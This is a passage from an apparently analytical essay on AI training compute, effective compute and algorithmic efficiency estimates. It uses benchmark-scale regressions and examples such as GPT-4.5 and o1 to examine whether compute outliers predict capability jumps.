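The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.39 units is about 9 ECI points, or eight months of recent progress. The lowest and highest k of the three families give 7 and 11 points. These figures are a reasonable estimate of what a developer gains by training a model with ten times the planned compute and changing nothing else. But real outliers usually come with other changes, and their rivals use different methods.

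#### The test on conventional models

The regression by Mertens and colleagues comes close to testing whether a model's distance from the compute trend predicts its distance from the capability trend, although they didn't present it that way. When a regression includes release date, its slope for compute is mathematically the same as the slope between those two distances. Their main version uses three broad periods, which leaves some growth within each one, but the results barely changed when they used quarters or a smooth monthly trend instead. The slope is 0.79 with a standard error of 0.19, so among these models, those with more compute than their contemporaries fairly clearly tend to score higher.

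It's a loose relationship, however. Among models from major developers, and after allowing for period and developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of each FLOP as those at the 10th. If efficiency is normally distributed on a log scale, its standard deviation is log₁₀(41) / 2.56 ≈ 0.63 orders of magnitude. For two models from the same developer and period, that implies:

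| Compute advantage of the larger model | Chance that it scores higher |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 99% |

So a hundredfold outlier should almost always outperform its developer's other models, while a threefold one often won't. An outlier would be less likely to outperform other developers' models. These odds may be somewhat better for carefully built flagship models, because the spread of 41 also reflects errors in the compute figures and models that developers specialised for one kind of task.

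Most of the 809 models are open, and 770 are built on just 211 base models. Models built on the same base have almost the same compute, so the sample contains much less independent information than its size suggests. The sample is also weak evidence about capability jumps, because outscoring a contemporary is much easier than surprising specialists.

Nobody seems to have published the same test for outliers among the leading closed models, where most of the recent jumps occurred. The obstacle is the shortage of compute figures for those models, which Epoch AI staff also mentioned in a discussion of the ECI. METR saw Anthropic's internal compute data in 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. That conclusion is about the company's whole trend, so a larger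 training run could still explain a single model's lead.

### Effective compute

If later models do more with each FLOP, comparing models from different years by raw compute understates the later ones. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by an efficiency factor, which is 1 at a chosen base date and grows as methods improve. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in January 2023, the base date, and efficiency doubles every eight months. By January 2025 it has doubled three times, so the factor is 8. A model trained then with 1.25e24 FLOP has an effective compute of 8 × 1.25e24 = 1e25 FLOP and should perform about as well as the older model.

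The eight-month doubling time, already used for the transformer and GPT-4.5, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Rahman, Guo and others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives that study's total as a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. It also cites Parker Whitfill's objection that later models had both better methods and more compute, so a statistical fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill thinks correcting for this could reduce the total by about a factor of ten.

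*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this problem by estimating k within the Llama families and then tracking how b changes among frontier models. It estimates that k is 0.168 and that b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year. A simple regression on date and compute gives a factor of 20 a year.

Controlled experiments avoid the problem. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, six years of improvements were worth a factor of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model design. The two were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44, or 1.9 per year.

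| Source | What it covers | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same years, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier models on a combined scale | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 1e19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9 |

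Growth by a factor of 1.9 a year compounds to 3.6 over two years, while growth by a factor of 6 a year compounds to 36. This tenfold difference is as large as the compute gap that makes many models outliers. The growth also may not be steady. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, all of the shared improvement comes between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third.

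#### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that a single factor for each year makes sense. They trained small transformers with and without various improvements made since 2017, and compared them with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before the transformer. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute. Their gains overlapped, so all the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

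The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, by contrast, grew with compute. Transformers needed about 1/8 of the compute to reach an easy loss target and about 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, which the paper takes as typical of notable models in 2023, the switch to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. The better split of compute that Chinchilla introduced multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400. This estimate extrapolates very far from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned.

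If the finding is right, the efficiency factor depends on the amount of compute. Suppose loss (above its floor) falls with compute C as C^(−a) for an old method and as C^(−b) for a new one, where b is 20% larger than a. Using ten times as much compute with the new method then reduces loss by the same factor as using about 16 times as much (10^1.2) with the old one. A compute outlier would gain both from its extra compute and from methods that work better at that scale.

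The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same method. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

#### Post-training as equivalent compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring post-training improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. This is how much more training compute the unimproved model would have needed to perform as well as the improved one.

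o1 is a good example. It scores 2.28 on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scores 1.77. With the average k, the compute-equivalent gain is

exp((2.28 − 1.77) / 0.168) ≈ 21

and it ranges from 13 to 70 across the three Llama families. Some of that gain comes from o1's longer working on each question. Still, a model that looked ordinary in raw FLOP has about 21 times GPT-4o's effective compute, which makes it look like an outlier.

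### Efficiency factors inferred from scores

The trouble with this result is that the factor of 21 came from o1's score. Naturally, the score then matches the effective compute. The same thing happens with any number of models if each gets its own efficiency factor. In the formula capability = k × ln(compute) + b, choose a reference value b₀ and give each model the factor exp((b − b₀) / k). Then

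k × ln(effective compute) + b₀ = k × ln(compute) + b = capability

and every model lies exactly on the line. This would still be true if someone shuffled the compute figures at random among the models, so the perfect fit is no evidence that compute matters.

Giving all models from the same date the same factor avoids most of this circularity, but it doesn't improve the test of outliers. It raises the trend at that date by as much as it raises each model's log compute, so a model that was ten times above the compute trend is still ten times above it. A common factor only helps to compare models from different years.

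Adjusting for efficiency growth doesn't always improve the prediction. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, which should have added 0.39 units of capability, and the actual gain was 0.49. Adding almost two years of efficiency growth at 0.297 units a year raises the predicted gain to about 0.97, twice the actual one. The efficiency trend includes reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 wasn't one. OpenAI knew that in advance, but anyone trying to reduce the efficiency adjustment to account for it would have needed other models' scores to estimate by how much.

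Forecasters could estimate a developer's compute efficiency from its past models and use that estimate to predict the capability of its next one. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and that Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently. (The Microsoft estimate excludes the compute used to generate synthetic text, which made up part of its small models' training data.) Such predictions would be weak, however, because efficiency varies so much between models from the same company.

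A proper test would need measurements made before anyone has seen the large model's scores. The developer would train small models with the old and new methods, fit a curve to each, and extrapolate the difference to the planned run. The small models would need to span several sizes, since Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method can look unimpressive in small experiments and still be very valuable at scale. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss shows that developers can predict at least loss accurately in this way. Extrapolating the past rate of improvement would be a poor substitute, because it would have missed the acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

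Once pretraining is finished, the measured loss could replace the forecast. Kaplan writes that loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Pachocki wants developers to adopt it as a common measure, which would require them to test on the same text. The developer would also need to forecast the gain from reinforcement learning separately, perhaps by training a smaller model the same way and testing it with a fixed amount of computation per question. The developer would have to record the predicted score and the chosen benchmarks before testing the finished model.
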